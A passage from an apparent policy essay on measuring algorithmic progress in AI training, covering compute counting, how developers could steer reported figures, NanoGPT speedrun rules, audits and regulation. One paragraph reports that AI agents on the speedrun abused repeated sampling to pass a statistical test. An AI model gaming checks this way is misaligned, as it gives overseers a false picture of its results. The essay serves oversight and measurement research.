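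In reinforcement learning, a careless count can distort a developer's figure much more, because generating the attempts can take far more compute than learning from them. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, which learned by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4e13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 1e11, so a developer that counted only the training would have reported less than a five-hundredth of the compute. Erben and colleagues would include the search because the positions it generated were useful mainly to that version of the program and would lose much of their value for training a different one.

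Language models also generate attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning, and many of these fail. The Commission's rule on discarded samples suggests that the compute used for failed attempts should count, but the guidelines don't discuss reinforcement learning directly. They exclude the compute used to train a reward model, a separate model that scores the attempts. They don't specify whether running the reward model counts, though the general rule about compute that contributes to capabilities seems to include it.

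In other forms of post-training, Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to produce data that other developers could reuse. To train Tülu 405B, the Allen Institute for AI had a pool of models answer a set of prompts, had a strong model such as GPT-4o grade the answers, and trained Tülu on pairs of better and worse answers. Others could reuse the prompts, answers and grades, so Erben and colleagues would count only the final training and the calculations specific to Tülu. A developer that switched from this method to reinforcement learning would have to start counting the compute its model used to generate answers. It also couldn't have counted the grading exactly, because outside customers don't know how many FLOP GPT-4o uses.

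### Research and failed runs

DeepSeek's technical report on DeepSeek-V3, the base model for DeepSeek-R1, gives a training cost of $5.576 million. The company multiplied about 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It said the figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. A reader who compared this figure with another company's whole research budget would greatly overestimate DeepSeek's lead.

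It is reasonable to leave research compute out of a reference run's total, because the run measures what a company's research has achieved, not how much compute that research used. If research compute counted, a company would look least efficient in the year it made a breakthrough. The Commission leaves out exploratory research for a related reason, that such research improves the model only through what people learn from it. *Please Report Your Compute* (Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu, 2023) also recommends the compute of the final training run as the main figure, though it describes including earlier experiments and tuning as more rigorous but harder.

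The line between research and the test is less clear. Suppose a developer tries runs of 5e23, 1e24 and 2e24 FLOP, and only the last reaches a fixed target. A developer that counts only the successful run would report 2e24 FLOP, while one that counts all three would report 3.5e24 and seem 1.75 times less efficient, even with an identical recipe. Developers also differ in how many small runs they use to choose settings for the test, and a company with more chips can search longer for good settings.

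### Counting the operations

All three sets of rules count low-precision operations in full. Developers increasingly train with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, because chips can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second. The Frontier Model Forum argues that capabilities depend mainly on the number of operations, and Erben and colleagues say that differences in precision have only a marginal effect on capabilities. Counting all operations equally makes two developers' figures comparable, but it hides the time saved by using lower precision and can make a faster run look less efficient. If a switch to 8-bit numbers requires 10% more operations and each takes half as long, the run takes 45% less time on the same chips, but its reported FLOP rises by 10%.

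Number precision causes more trouble when developers calculate their FLOP from hardware. They multiply the number of chips, the time the chips ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed achieved. Peak speed depends on the number format, so Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu ask developers to report the format. A developer that combined the 8-bit peak speed with a utilisation rate measured against the 16-bit peak would mistakenly double its figure.

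Utilisation is uncertain. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with a billion parameters took 370,000 chip-hours, and an assumed utilisation of 50% gives 6.5e23 FLOP. Erben and colleagues say large training runs typically reach 20% to 60%. At those rates, the same chip-hours would give from 2.6e23 to 7.8e23 FLOP, a threefold range.

The other method calculates the number of operations from the model's architecture, often as six times parameters times tokens. It needs no utilisation rate, but developers can miscount. For a mixture-of-experts model, they should count only the parameters that process each token. If each token passes through an eighth of the parameters, including all of them overstates the compute eightfold. Developers should also count a combined multiplication and addition as two operations, since counting it as one halves the figure. Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu found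 that automatic counting tools also sometimes overcount or undercount.

The two methods often disagree. Across 23 estimates, Erben and colleagues found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They propose that developers report both results and use the geometric mean, which would reduce the typical gap to a factor of about 1.18. If the compute needed for a target halves every eight months, a factor of 1.4 equals about four months of progress.

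The Commission's 30% tolerance allows larger gaps. Two developers could report the same figure when one had used 1.86 times as much compute as the other, which is equivalent to about seven months of progress. That tolerance is acceptable for a threshold of 1e25 FLOP, which is meant to sort models by order of magnitude, but it is too loose for comparing A and B. If both figures could be off by 30%, B's corrected lead of a factor of 1.2 could be anything from a lead of 2.2 to a deficit of 1.6.

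### One developer compared with itself

Much of this matters less if a developer's figures are compared only with its own earlier ones, because any constant error cancels. If a developer always counts a combined multiplication and addition as one operation, every figure is half what it should be, but the ratio between this year's and last year's is correct. The same is true of an unusual tokeniser or an overestimate of utilisation, as long as neither changes. Anthropic's threshold for acceleration, discussed earlier, concerns its own rate of progress, so it doesn't depend on whether Anthropic is ahead of Google.

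The argument fails if the share of compute that the developer leaves out changes over time. Let s₀ be that share at the first test and s₁ the share at a later one. Then

reported gain = true gain × (1 − s₀) / (1 − s₁)

To show the effect as a trend in B's lead over A, suppose B used only web text at first and then relied more and more on synthetic data.

| Test | Final run | Data generation | Total |
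|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2e24 | 0 | 2e24 |
| A year later | 1e24 | 6e23 | 1.6e24 |
| Two years later | 5e23 | 1.2e24 | 1.7e24 |

If B counts only the final run, its reported compute halves every year and its gain over two years is a factor of 4. If B also counts data generation, the gain is a factor of about 1.2, and total compute rises slightly in the second year. B's trend is as misleading as its comparison with A, even though B has counted compute the same way throughout.

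Distillation distorts a developer's trend even under the Commission's rules. A company's flagship models take more compute each year, and it can use each new flagship to teach the small model in its reference run. A better teacher helps the small model reach the target with less training, so the reported gain would grow because the company bought more chips, even if its researchers had found nothing new. Using the same counting rule every year doesn't prevent this if the rule leaves out the teacher's compute.

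The meaning of a target can also change while its stated value stays the same. The longer a benchmark has been public, the more likely it is that its questions, or close imitations of them, are in the training data. Epoch AI's author thinks that tuning to benchmarks should make readers only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models do generalise to some extent. The effect may still distort a single developer's trend, since it may grow with time and so not cancel out. A loss target has a similar weakness if the test text is public, and losses per token are no longer comparable if the developer changes its tokeniser.

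A steady drift in the omitted share does less harm to the search for acceleration than a sudden change. If the omitted share makes every year's gain look 1.5 times its true size, a real doubling of the pace will still stand out. But a developer that moves to synthetic data in a single year will appear to have had a burst of research progress. A developer that has logged the compute for data generation and post-training separately can recount its old runs under a new rule without training anything again. A change of target is harder to correct for, because the developer has to rerun the old recipe to find how much compute it needs to reach the new target.

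The industry average that Chan and colleagues suggest would average rates of change, so differences in level between developers' figures would affect it less. Drift would still affect it. Developers have taken up distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training over the same few years, so their errors probably point in the same direction and would not average out.

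## Whether a developer can steer its figure

Even if all developers counted compute the same way, each would still decide how hard to work on its reference run. It chooses how many trial runs to make beforehand, which target to announce and which of its improvements to include. It can make all these choices without lying, and a small change may be enough to matter.

Suppose a safety rule applied once a company's recipes were improving at twice their normal pace, taking as normal the halving of compute every eight months that Ho and colleagues estimated. At twice that pace, the compute needed for a target falls 8-fold in a year. At 1.9 times, the speed-up METR found on Anthropic's index, it falls 7.2-fold. A company at the threshold could therefore land just below it by using 11% more compute than it needed in its latest run.

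### Reasons to look fast and reasons to look slow

A large gain is good advertising. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could omit weak results on tests of AI research skill, and the same could happen with compute efficiency. A company that ran the test every quarter but chose when to publish could release only its best quarters without reporting a false number.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) looks at laws that apply to models above a set development cost or amount of training compute. It argues that loose counting rules give developers a strong incentive to make the count look small, a practice it calls "creative compliance".

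To stay under a compute threshold, a company wants a low compute count for its flagship. If there is also a threshold for algorithmic progress, it wants a high count for its latest reference run, because that makes the gain look small. Protecting trade secrets is another reason for a company to make its progress look slow. A company subject to both thresholds would want to count narrowly for the flagship and generously for the reference run. An auditor could catch this by checking that the company applied the same rules to both runs.

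Hiding an acceleration in algorithmic efficiency gets harder every year. If a developer's true gain rises from 2.8 times a year to 8 and it keeps reporting 2.8, its reference run must use about 2.9 times as much compute as necessary after one year, 8 times as much after two and 23 times as much after three. Outsiders could easily miss the excess in the first year, but a factor of 23 would be hard to reconcile with the small, cheap models the developer sells.

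### Moving the figure without a false statement

Tuning is the simplest way to improve a result. A training run has dozens of settings, such as the size of each update to the model and how quickly the updates shrink, and developers try different values in trial runs and keep the best. Repeating a reference run takes little compute, and the amount relative to the flagship falls over time. In the earlier example of a fixed target, the reference run used about a ten-thousandth of the flagship's compute after three years. The developer could repeat that run 100 times with 1% of the flagship's compute, but it would train the flagship only once, so the reported gain would reflect tuning that the flagship never had.

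A developer can also inflate its figure by tuning the old recipe poorly when rerunning it for comparison. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, removing one badly chosen setting from a small LSTM improved it as much as using about 8 times the compute, so a careless baseline alone can create a large apparent gain.

A developer can also train on material that resembles the test without copying any of its questions. The small model in the earlier example of school maths problems improved this way, using synthetic data. The measured rate of progress also depends on which benchmark score is chosen as the target, and in MIRI's study it differed enormously from one score to the next. One company's figures would probably vary less, but a company with years of internal results could easily find a score at which it had improved unusually fast.

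A developer can report a low gain by leaving its best recipe out of the reference run. It could say that a new method is confidential or not yet adapted to small runs, and either might be true. It could also hold an improvement back until the next quarter's run, which would spread a sudden burst of progress over several reports.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Public contests with a fixed target give some idea of how far such choices can move a result, because entrants try everything the rules allow. The NanoGPT speedrun is the closest to a fixed-capability test. Entrants compete to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 in the shortest time, using eight Nvidia H100 chips and FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The target comes from Andrej Karpathy's May 2024 reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which took 45 minutes. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) lists the records that followed.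 By early 2025, the record was about 3 minutes, and training took 0.73 billion tokens, down from 10 billion in Karpathy's run.

By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than at the start (METR, 2026). Two months later, three Yale students cut it to 81.2 seconds. They beat the previous record by 0.6 seconds after dozens of failed experiments, according to *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026).

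METR's author sorted all the records by how original their ideas were, with help from an AI coding assistant. Changes classed as shallow or moderate together made training about 21 times faster, out of a total speedup of 31 times. Since the gains multiply, the deeper ideas contributed only another factor of 1.5. Shallow changes include upgrading a software library or lowering a cap on the model's output values from 30 to 15. One record cut training time by about 30%, mainly by moving to a newly released tool for programming the attention mechanism.

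Where the ideas came from matters even more for reference runs. Techniques that entrants copied directly from papers or software libraries made the run 6.7 times faster, adapted techniques made it 3 times faster, and ideas invented in the contest made it only 1.6 times faster. Most of the first 20 records brought an old training script up to date with what researchers elsewhere already knew. A company that began its reference runs from an old script would see similar gains in its first few reports, even if it had been using the same techniques in its flagship model for years.

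This is clearest in newly launched contests. In a contest for LoRA, a low-compute method of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to a finished model, entrants must bring a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 57% on the same school maths benchmark. The organiser, who posts on Hugging Face as vineeth98, reported that the time fell from 11 minutes 57 seconds to 1 minute 44 seconds in three days. This nearly sevenfold gain came from cutting down the training data and calculating the loss in smaller pieces.

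Progress on a fixed target is also uneven. The speedrun's record stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell by 20% in three months, as *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes. If a company reported such a burst, outsiders could think its research had sped up when it had only given the task more attention.

### What the speedrun's rules prevent

The speedrun's rules grew partly in response to what entrants did. Entrants may not change the training or test text, or how it is split into tokens. In January 2025, one entrant used a better tokeniser that nearly halved the vocabulary and finished in 2.77 minutes, when the record was 2.99. The model learned no more from each piece of text, but the smaller vocabulary reduced the computation needed. Jordan called the run interesting but disallowed it. In a company's reference run, the same change would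 be a real improvement, but the company could no longer compare its loss with earlier ones.

Another rule stops entrants from moving work outside the timed run. A setting in the training software could cut about 3 seconds from the timed run but added about 25 minutes of untimed preparation. Jordan banned it after the 21st record and also began timing ten warm-up steps that had previously been untimed. When he timed the 21st record again under the new rules, the same method took 2.997 minutes instead of 2.933. Moving compute from training to the generation of synthetic data also shifts work out of the measured run, on a much larger scale.

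The remaining rule requires entrants to submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 1%, that the average loss is no higher than 3.28. This reduces the role of luck, since training involves random choices, such as the model's starting values. A number called the seed sets these choices, and two runs of the same recipe with different seeds end with slightly different losses.

This rule fails if entrants can keep trying. A recipe whose true average is exactly 3.28 would pass about once in 100 attempts, so someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of passing at least once. The AI company Prime Intellect ran into a version of this problem in earlier experiments, when AI agents working on the speedrun abused the number of samples to get through the statistical test. For *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the company therefore fixed the number of runs at eight, chose the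 seeds itself and locked the program that checked the result. The agents also had to beat 3.27859 instead of 3.28, which a recipe with a true average of 3.28 would do by luck about once in 1,000 attempts. Under this standard, a recipe that the public leaderboard had accepted at 3,250 training steps needed 3,290.

Luck is a minor problem compared with tuning. Prime Intellect's margin implies that the loss of a single run typically varies by about 0.0013 from seed to seed. The luckiest of 100 runs that differ only in seed would finish with a loss about 0.003 below the average, which corresponds to only 2% or 3% of the compute on the scaling curve in the first section. In the same experiment, the best agent cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, or 17%, in under nine days by adjusting the recipe.

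### Tuning without limit

Prime Intellect's agents competed in the speedrun's optimiser track, which is even closer to a fixed-model test than the main contest is. Entrants must use a fixed model and dataset, and may change only the optimiser, the starting values and related settings. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss.

In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents made about 10,000 runs over two weeks, using about 14,000 hours of chip time. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. Most of its method came from ideas people had already published, and when the company required the agents to propose new ones, they couldn't improve on the baseline. The 2,930 figure leaves out the compute used in the search, because the contest counts only the steps of the successful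 recipe.

The agents also learned to plan a training schedule longer than the run they needed. One schedule was 3,050 steps long, but the model reached the target at about 2,920. A developer that reports the compute used up to that point can improve its figure by a few per cent this way without improving the recipe.

The rules also did not stop entrants from specialising in one small model and one public test text. A post comparing the contest with Gundlach and colleagues' study, *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, states that the speedrun "suffers from benchmark hacking" and misses effects that depend on scale. Jordan concedes that some of the methods probably won't scale. Others do, such as the Muon optimiser described earlier.

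Jordan also scaled up the October 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters, about 12 times the size used in the contest. It matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense for $233, while Karpathy's reproduction cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. At the contest's size, the same version was between 3.4 and 3.8 times faster than the starting point. The two figures use different targets, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the gain, though not all, carried over to the larger size.

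### Contests with broader targets

Karpathy runs a related leaderboard for nanochat, his own small training program. The target is the original GPT-2's score on CORE, which combines 22 tests, so specialising in one test helps much less than it would on a single benchmark. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's chips for seven days, at a cost of about $43,000. By the end of January 2026, Karpathy could beat its score in 3.04 hours on one machine with eight H100s, for about $73. He concluded that the cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year (quoted in Willison, 2026). Many of the improvements came from the speedrun.

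That 600-fold figure includes gains from cheaper and faster chips. METR cites two other estimates of progress since GPT-2, made for the speedrun. Whitfill put the speed-up on fixed hardware at 707-fold, and Gundlach put the reduction in cost at about 75-fold. Yet both estimated that efficiency measured in FLOP had improved by only 1.6 to 1.7 times a year, which comes to roughly 27 to 41 times over seven years. These estimates don't all concern the same version of GPT-2, but they show how much a company could change its figure by choosing the measure after seeing its results.

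OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest fixes the budget instead of the target. Its rules for *record submissions* allow ten minutes of training on eight H100s and another ten minutes for the test. The test is limited because entrants may use any method to improve the model's predictions during it, and could otherwise do most of the computation then. A new record must also lower the loss by at least 0.005 and pass the same 1% significance test as in the speedrun. On the earlier scaling curve, at a loss of 2.40, an improvement of 0.005 corresponds to about 11% of the compute. That is also the gap between speed-ups of 1.9 and 2 in the safety threshold example.

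Two contests run by MLCommons, an industry consortium, address tuning more directly. One of them, MLPerf Training, measures how long a computer system takes to train a given model to a set quality. Chip makers and cloud companies enter it to advertise their hardware. In the main division, everyone trains the same model, and MLCommons compares the amount of data each entry needed with a set of earlier runs, called reference convergence points. An entry that needed significantly less data than those runs fails the check, because the likely causes are lucky seeds or special tuning. Entrants may also adopt one another's settings after the deadline, which reduces the advantage of having the most chips to search for good settings.

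The convergence check would not work in that form for a reference training run, because the run is meant to measure how much faster a new recipe learns than the old one. An auditor could still use old results to spot a suspicious jump and ask the developer which change to the recipe caused it.

AlgoPerf measures how quickly training algorithms, mainly optimisers, reach set targets on fixed hardware. Its eight workloads include image recognition, translation and speech recognition. In one version of the contest, entrants submit a single range of settings for all the workloads, and the organisers try only five combinations from it for each workload. In the other, the algorithm must choose its own settings, and the time this takes counts towards its training time. The organisers add modified workloads after entrants have submitted their code, so nobody can prepare for them. In 2024, the winner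 of the version with submitted settings was about 28% faster than a well-tuned standard optimiser.

AlgoPerf offers the best protection against tuning for one task, but each entry takes 40 runs (five trials on each of eight workloads), before any repeats. A developer could afford that with small models. At anything close to the scale of a flagship, 40 runs would cost more than the flagship.

| Contest | Rules | What the rules prevent | What they leave open |
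|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | Fixed text, 1% significance, no long preparation off the clock | Easier data, lucky runs, hidden work | Endless tuning against one public text |
| Speedrun's optimiser track | Fixed model, data and architecture | Gains from a different model or data | Thousands of uncounted trial runs |
| LoRA speedrun | Organiser reruns each record three times with new seeds | False reports, lucky runs | A badly tuned starting point |
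| GPT-2-level leaderboard | Target combines 22 tests | Specialising in one test | Gains from hardware when measured in dollars |
| Parameter Golf | Minimum improvement, time limit for testing | Trivial records, work moved into the test | Tuning for one task |
| MLPerf Training | Reference convergence points, shared settings | Lucky or specially tuned runs | Faster times from more chips |
| AlgoPerf | Five trials, varied and unseen workloads | Tuning for one task | High cost, small models only |

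### Why contests are an imperfect guide

Speedrun entrants publish their code, and their rivals read it. Each record comes with the exact changes, a description and usually a training log, and Jordan validates new records himself. Even so, the human entrants missed one error for months, until an AI agent found in early 2026 that the software had been silently ignoring one of the contest's settings. The code for a company's reference run would have far fewer readers, and the company's competitors, who have the strongest motive to look for errors, could not see it.

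Entrants also want to look fast, so contests provide no evidence about a developer that wants to look slow. A company close to a safety threshold would gain by submitting less than its best work, but no contest has a rule against this because entrants gain nothing by it.

The public record of the speedrun probably also understates the effort behind it. METR points out that the list shows only ideas that worked, so the number of failed attempts is unknown. Four records are credited to AI agents as well as people, but the teams behind them did not disclose how much compute the agents used. A developer's internal logs would show both the failed attempts and the compute, so an outside reviewer with access to them could judge how heavily the developer had tuned its reference run.

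### Sealed tests and targets set in advance

If an outside body holds the test material, a developer can't train on it or select settings that happen to suit it. The speedrun lacks this protection because anyone can download the exact 10,485,760 tokens on which it measures loss. An outside body could collect new text after the developer freezes its recipe, much as AlgoPerf adds its modified workloads.

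New text will be easier or harder to predict than last year's, so the developer would have to keep the old model in working order and test it on the new text as well. Benchmark tasks are harder to renew because they take expert time to write. A sealed set becomes less secret each time the developer learns its score, and sealing doesn't stop a developer from training on large amounts of similar material, as in the maths example.

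Developers can also register their plans before the run, as medical researchers do to prevent selective reporting of favourable outcomes. The developer would state the target, the number of seeds, the tuning budget and the publication date in advance, so it could not later drop a quarter with bad results or switch to a better target. But it could still look through the learning curves of its past experiments and register the most convenient target. An outside body could prevent this by choosing the target itself, or by drawing it at random from a range once the recipe is frozen.

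### Witnesses inside the company

An outside evaluator could watch the reference run. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed placing third-party evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* that Altman, the head of OpenAI, had pledged to match this commitment. METR's assessment of Anthropic, described earlier, is the most detailed public example of what evaluators can do with this kind of access, though it drew on interviews and existing company data.

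A witness could confirm the amount of compute, the number of seeds and when the developer stopped the run. To judge the tuning that came before it, which takes place over weeks or months in many small experiments, the evaluator would also need the company's experiment logs.

The evaluator would also need to see the flagship's recipe to tell whether the developer had left its best methods out of the reference run. Comparing the code, data and settings of the two runs would show which improvements were missing, and the developer would have to explain each one. This is the most direct check for a figure that is too low, but it requires access to some of the company's most valuable secrets.

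The company has to agree to access on those terms, and it may limit what becomes public, as Anthropic did with METR's report. An evaluator could still publish a short conclusion, such as that the reference run used the same recipe as the flagship apart from changes needed for its size. The public would have to trust the evaluator's judgement, and the company could choose a different evaluator next time if it disliked the result.

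### Repeating part of a run

An evaluator can check a run with less compute by repeating small parts of it afterwards. During training, the developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, along with the code, the seeds and the order of the training data. It gives the evaluator a digital fingerprint of each saved copy, so that the evaluator can detect any later change. The evaluator then picks some of the intervals at random, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy.

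Suppose the developer divides the run into 1,000 intervals and the records for 5% of them are false. An evaluator who repeats 59 intervals chosen at random has a 95% chance of including at least one with false records. This takes about 6% of the full run's compute, or about 1.5e22 FLOP for a reference run of 2.5e23 FLOP. The evaluator should always include the first interval, because a developer could otherwise save a great deal of compute by starting from a partly trained model instead of random values.

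The repeated intervals won't match exactly. Many of Prime Intellect's agents found that rerunning a recipe with the same seed gives a slightly different loss, because the chips don't always add numbers in the same order. These differences are much smaller than those between seeds, so a reasonable tolerance would still expose most false records. Setting the tolerance would be harder for a large run on thousands of chips, and the evaluator would ideally have the same type of chip as the developer.

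Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because small numerical differences can lead the model to write a different answer, and the two runs then learn from different attempts. The developer could save every attempt so that the evaluator could repeat the learning on the same attempts, and the evaluator could check separately that the model was likely to have written them.

Repeating parts of a run can confirm that the developer did the training it recorded, but can't show how many other runs the developer tried, how it made the training data or whether a better recipe was available. Casper and colleagues propose that developers submit itemised compute reports that outsiders can audit, with a reason for every estimate and exemption, as companies do for their financial accounts. Such a report would cover the data and any earlier runs, though an omission would be harder to find than a false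 entry in the training records.

Evaluators can also look for a recipe that the developer left out by comparing its reference figure with its other results. If Anthropic had reported an unchanged rate of algorithmic progress for the period METR assessed, for example, that would have been hard to reconcile with a speed-up that faster compute growth could not explain. A mismatch could have an innocent explanation, such as improvements that help only at the flagship's scale, but it would give evaluators a reason to ask for the flagship's recipe.

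## What a reporting rule would have to specify

None of the main laws on advanced AI requires a developer to report how efficient its training recipe is. The EU's AI Act and a bill before the US Congress both direct officials to consider algorithmic progress when they revise their compute thresholds, but neither requires developers to measure it.

### What the law asks for now

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the European Commission must amend the AI Act's threshold of 1e25 FLOP when developments such as algorithmic improvements make this necessary "to reflect the state of the art".

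Developers also have to document each model. The list in Prighter's copy of the Act's *Annex XI* includes the FLOP used, training time, energy consumption and how the developer obtained and selected its data. These items describe one finished model, and a developer doesn't have to estimate how much compute the same model would have needed with last year's recipe.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to request this documentation, run its own evaluations and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Office could therefore compare many developers' compute figures with its own test results to estimate algorithmic progress, as outside researchers do. It would have better data than they do, but it would still be comparing finished models, so the selection bias that Whitfill identified would remain.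 It would also need staff for this work, and its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the new powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require the largest developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally. IFP notes that neither law requires disclosure specific to automated AI research.

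The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put similar duties into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in committee in September. The bill covers models trained with more than 1e26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Large developers would send the Department of Commerce a confidential summary of the risks from their internal use of such models, normally every three months. They would not have to include training compute or efficiency in that summary or in the public report on each new model.

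The bill would also stop states from adding their own transparency requirements on catastrophic risk from frontier AI (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026), so a state might not be able to require efficiency figures for that purpose.

Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, comes closer. IFP reports that it would require developers to notify the government about an internal model that has shown, unprompted, that it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. Officials would learn that a model has this ability, but not how fast the developer's recipe is improving.

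### Which way a threshold should move

A compute threshold meant to cover a certain capability has to fall as algorithmic progress lets developers reach that capability with less compute. If the threshold is meant to cover only the most advanced models, it has to rise, because leading developers keep using more compute.

The difference is already very large for the EU's threshold, which dates from 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability has since fallen by a factor of 3 a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated for earlier pre-training, a model as good as a 1e25 FLOP model from 2023 would now take about 3.7e23 FLOP. At Epoch AI's best guess of a factor of 10 a year, it would take 1e22 FLOP, which is below the 1e23 FLOP that the European Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. But if the largest training runs have grown by a factor of about 4 a year, a threshold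 that kept pace with them would now be around 6e26 FLOP.

Article 51's reference to the state of the art favours the higher figure, and so does the main complaint about the current threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 1e25 FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to this. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal note that lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. To follow the frontier, the Commission mainly needs to know how much compute developers use, which Annex XI already covers.

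The FRONTIER Act would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce to review the 1e26 threshold at least every two years, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", but the Under Secretary could only raise it. The bill also tells the Under Secretary to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 1e26 FLOP today will take about 1.1e25 in two years. If that capability is dangerous, the threshold should fall, but the Under Secretary could not lower it. Measurements of algorithmic efficiency would therefore be of limited use to the Under Secretary.

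### Setting thresholds and watching for acceleration

A government that sets a threshold by capability needs to know the least compute anyone could use to reach that capability. Suppose six developers report that they need 4e24, 8e24, 1.2e25, 1.8e25, 2e25 and 2.8e25 FLOP to reach a certain score. The average is 1.5e25, and a threshold set there would miss half of them. The relevant figure is the lowest, 4e24, even if the developer that reported it keeps its recipe secret, because the law has to cover that developer too.

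The reports may not cover the cheapest route. The quarterly summaries in the FRONTIER Act, for example, apply only to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model above the threshold and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. A smaller group that distils a public model or copies a published recipe would have nothing to file. A government could test that route itself. IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for evaluating AI, at least $84 million a year. A training run of 1e24 FLOP would cost about $1.4 million, less than 2% of that budget.

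Noticing an acceleration requires a steady series of results from each developer. Each developer has to count the same things every time and use its best methods, including unpublished ones, but its figures don't have to be comparable with other developers' figures. The table shows how this changes the design.

| Choice | To set a threshold by capability | To notice acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Result to use | The least compute anyone needs | Each developer's gain since its last test |
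| Size of run | Near the threshold | As near the flagship as the budget allows |
| Data and teacher models | Anything a newcomer could obtain | Whatever the developer uses for its flagship |
| Compute to count | What a newcomer would have to spend | Everything the developer spent, including on data and teachers |
| Interval | A year or more | About three months |

A rule that used one test for both purposes would serve one of them badly. A test of how cheaply a newcomer could catch up can legitimately allow distillation from a public model, but results obtained that way are weak evidence of the pace of a leading developer's research. The 2026 proposals are mainly about acceleration, so the choices below are for a rule with that purpose.

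### Target, data and timing

The rule could fix the compute and let performance vary, so that developers know in advance how much compute the test requires and the test doesn't shrink as their recipes improve. Suppose a developer trains its current recipe each year with 1e22, 1e23 and 1e24 FLOP and keeps the finished models. It can then fit a scaling curve to each year's three models and find the compute at which this year's recipe matches last year's largest model. If that is 2.5e23 FLOP, which lies between two of this year's runs, the gain is a factor of 4. Estimating how much compute last year's recipe would need to match this year's largest model is less reliable, because the developer would have to extend the old curve to around 4e24 FLOP, well beyond any run it had made.

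The rule should use two measures of performance: loss per character on newly collected text, and an average score over many benchmarks to cover post-training. It should also limit how much compute the model may use to answer benchmark questions. The authority can replace the text and questions every year if it also tests the previous year's saved models on the new material, which takes very little compute.

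Naming the benchmarks in the rule would be a mistake. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of a regulatory proposal that OpenAI published in June, points out that a US agency must consult the public and give reasons each time it changes a binding requirement. Models might reach the top of a benchmark before the agency finished replacing it. The rule could instead specify who chooses the tests, when they do so and how many old tests they must keep for comparison, and leave the list to a technical document.

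The rule would have to specify whether developers train on a common dataset or on their own data. With common data, a gain must come from the architecture, the optimiser or the schedule, and a developer can't improve its figure by buying better data. The dataset would have to be large, because a run of 1e24 FLOP can use 2 trillion tokens or more. But a common dataset hides improvements in data, which may account for much of recent progress, so an acceleration in a developer's data research would go unnoticed.

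The main reference runs should use the developer's own data. A second set, at the two smaller budgets, should use common data, and this set adds about 10% to the compute. If the gain at 1e23 FLOP is 4 with the developer's data and 2.5 with common data, better data probably accounts for some of the difference, but the two figures aren't enough to calculate exactly how much.

The rule has to say whether the compute count includes data generation, discarded samples, teacher models and post-training. In the earlier example, developer B could remove its data generation from the count by publishing the data. For the same loophole in threshold laws, Casper and colleagues suggest exempting free resources that come from others, but they say regulators may still want to count anything the developer itself released in, for example, the six months before it began work on the model. Developers should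 also report each category of compute separately, so that regulators can recalculate old figures if they later change what counts.

The rule also needs to limit the number of trial runs. It could allow five trials at each of the two smaller budgets, then a single run at 1e24 FLOP using the settings from those trials. Luck matters much less than tuning, as the NanoGPT speedrun showed, so there is little reason to repeat the largest run.

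How often to test depends on how quickly a change would show. Over six months, the compute needed for a target falls about 1.7-fold if it halves every eight months and 2.8-fold at twice that pace, so two quarterly tests could distinguish the two rates even with measurement errors of around 10%. But research progress is much less regular, as the speedrun's long plateaus suggest, and an official would probably want about a year of results before concluding that a developer's pace had doubled. Quarterly tests would still give earlier warning of a possible change. They could use the two smaller budgets, with the 1e24 run once a year to catch improvements that help only at larger scale.

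### The cost

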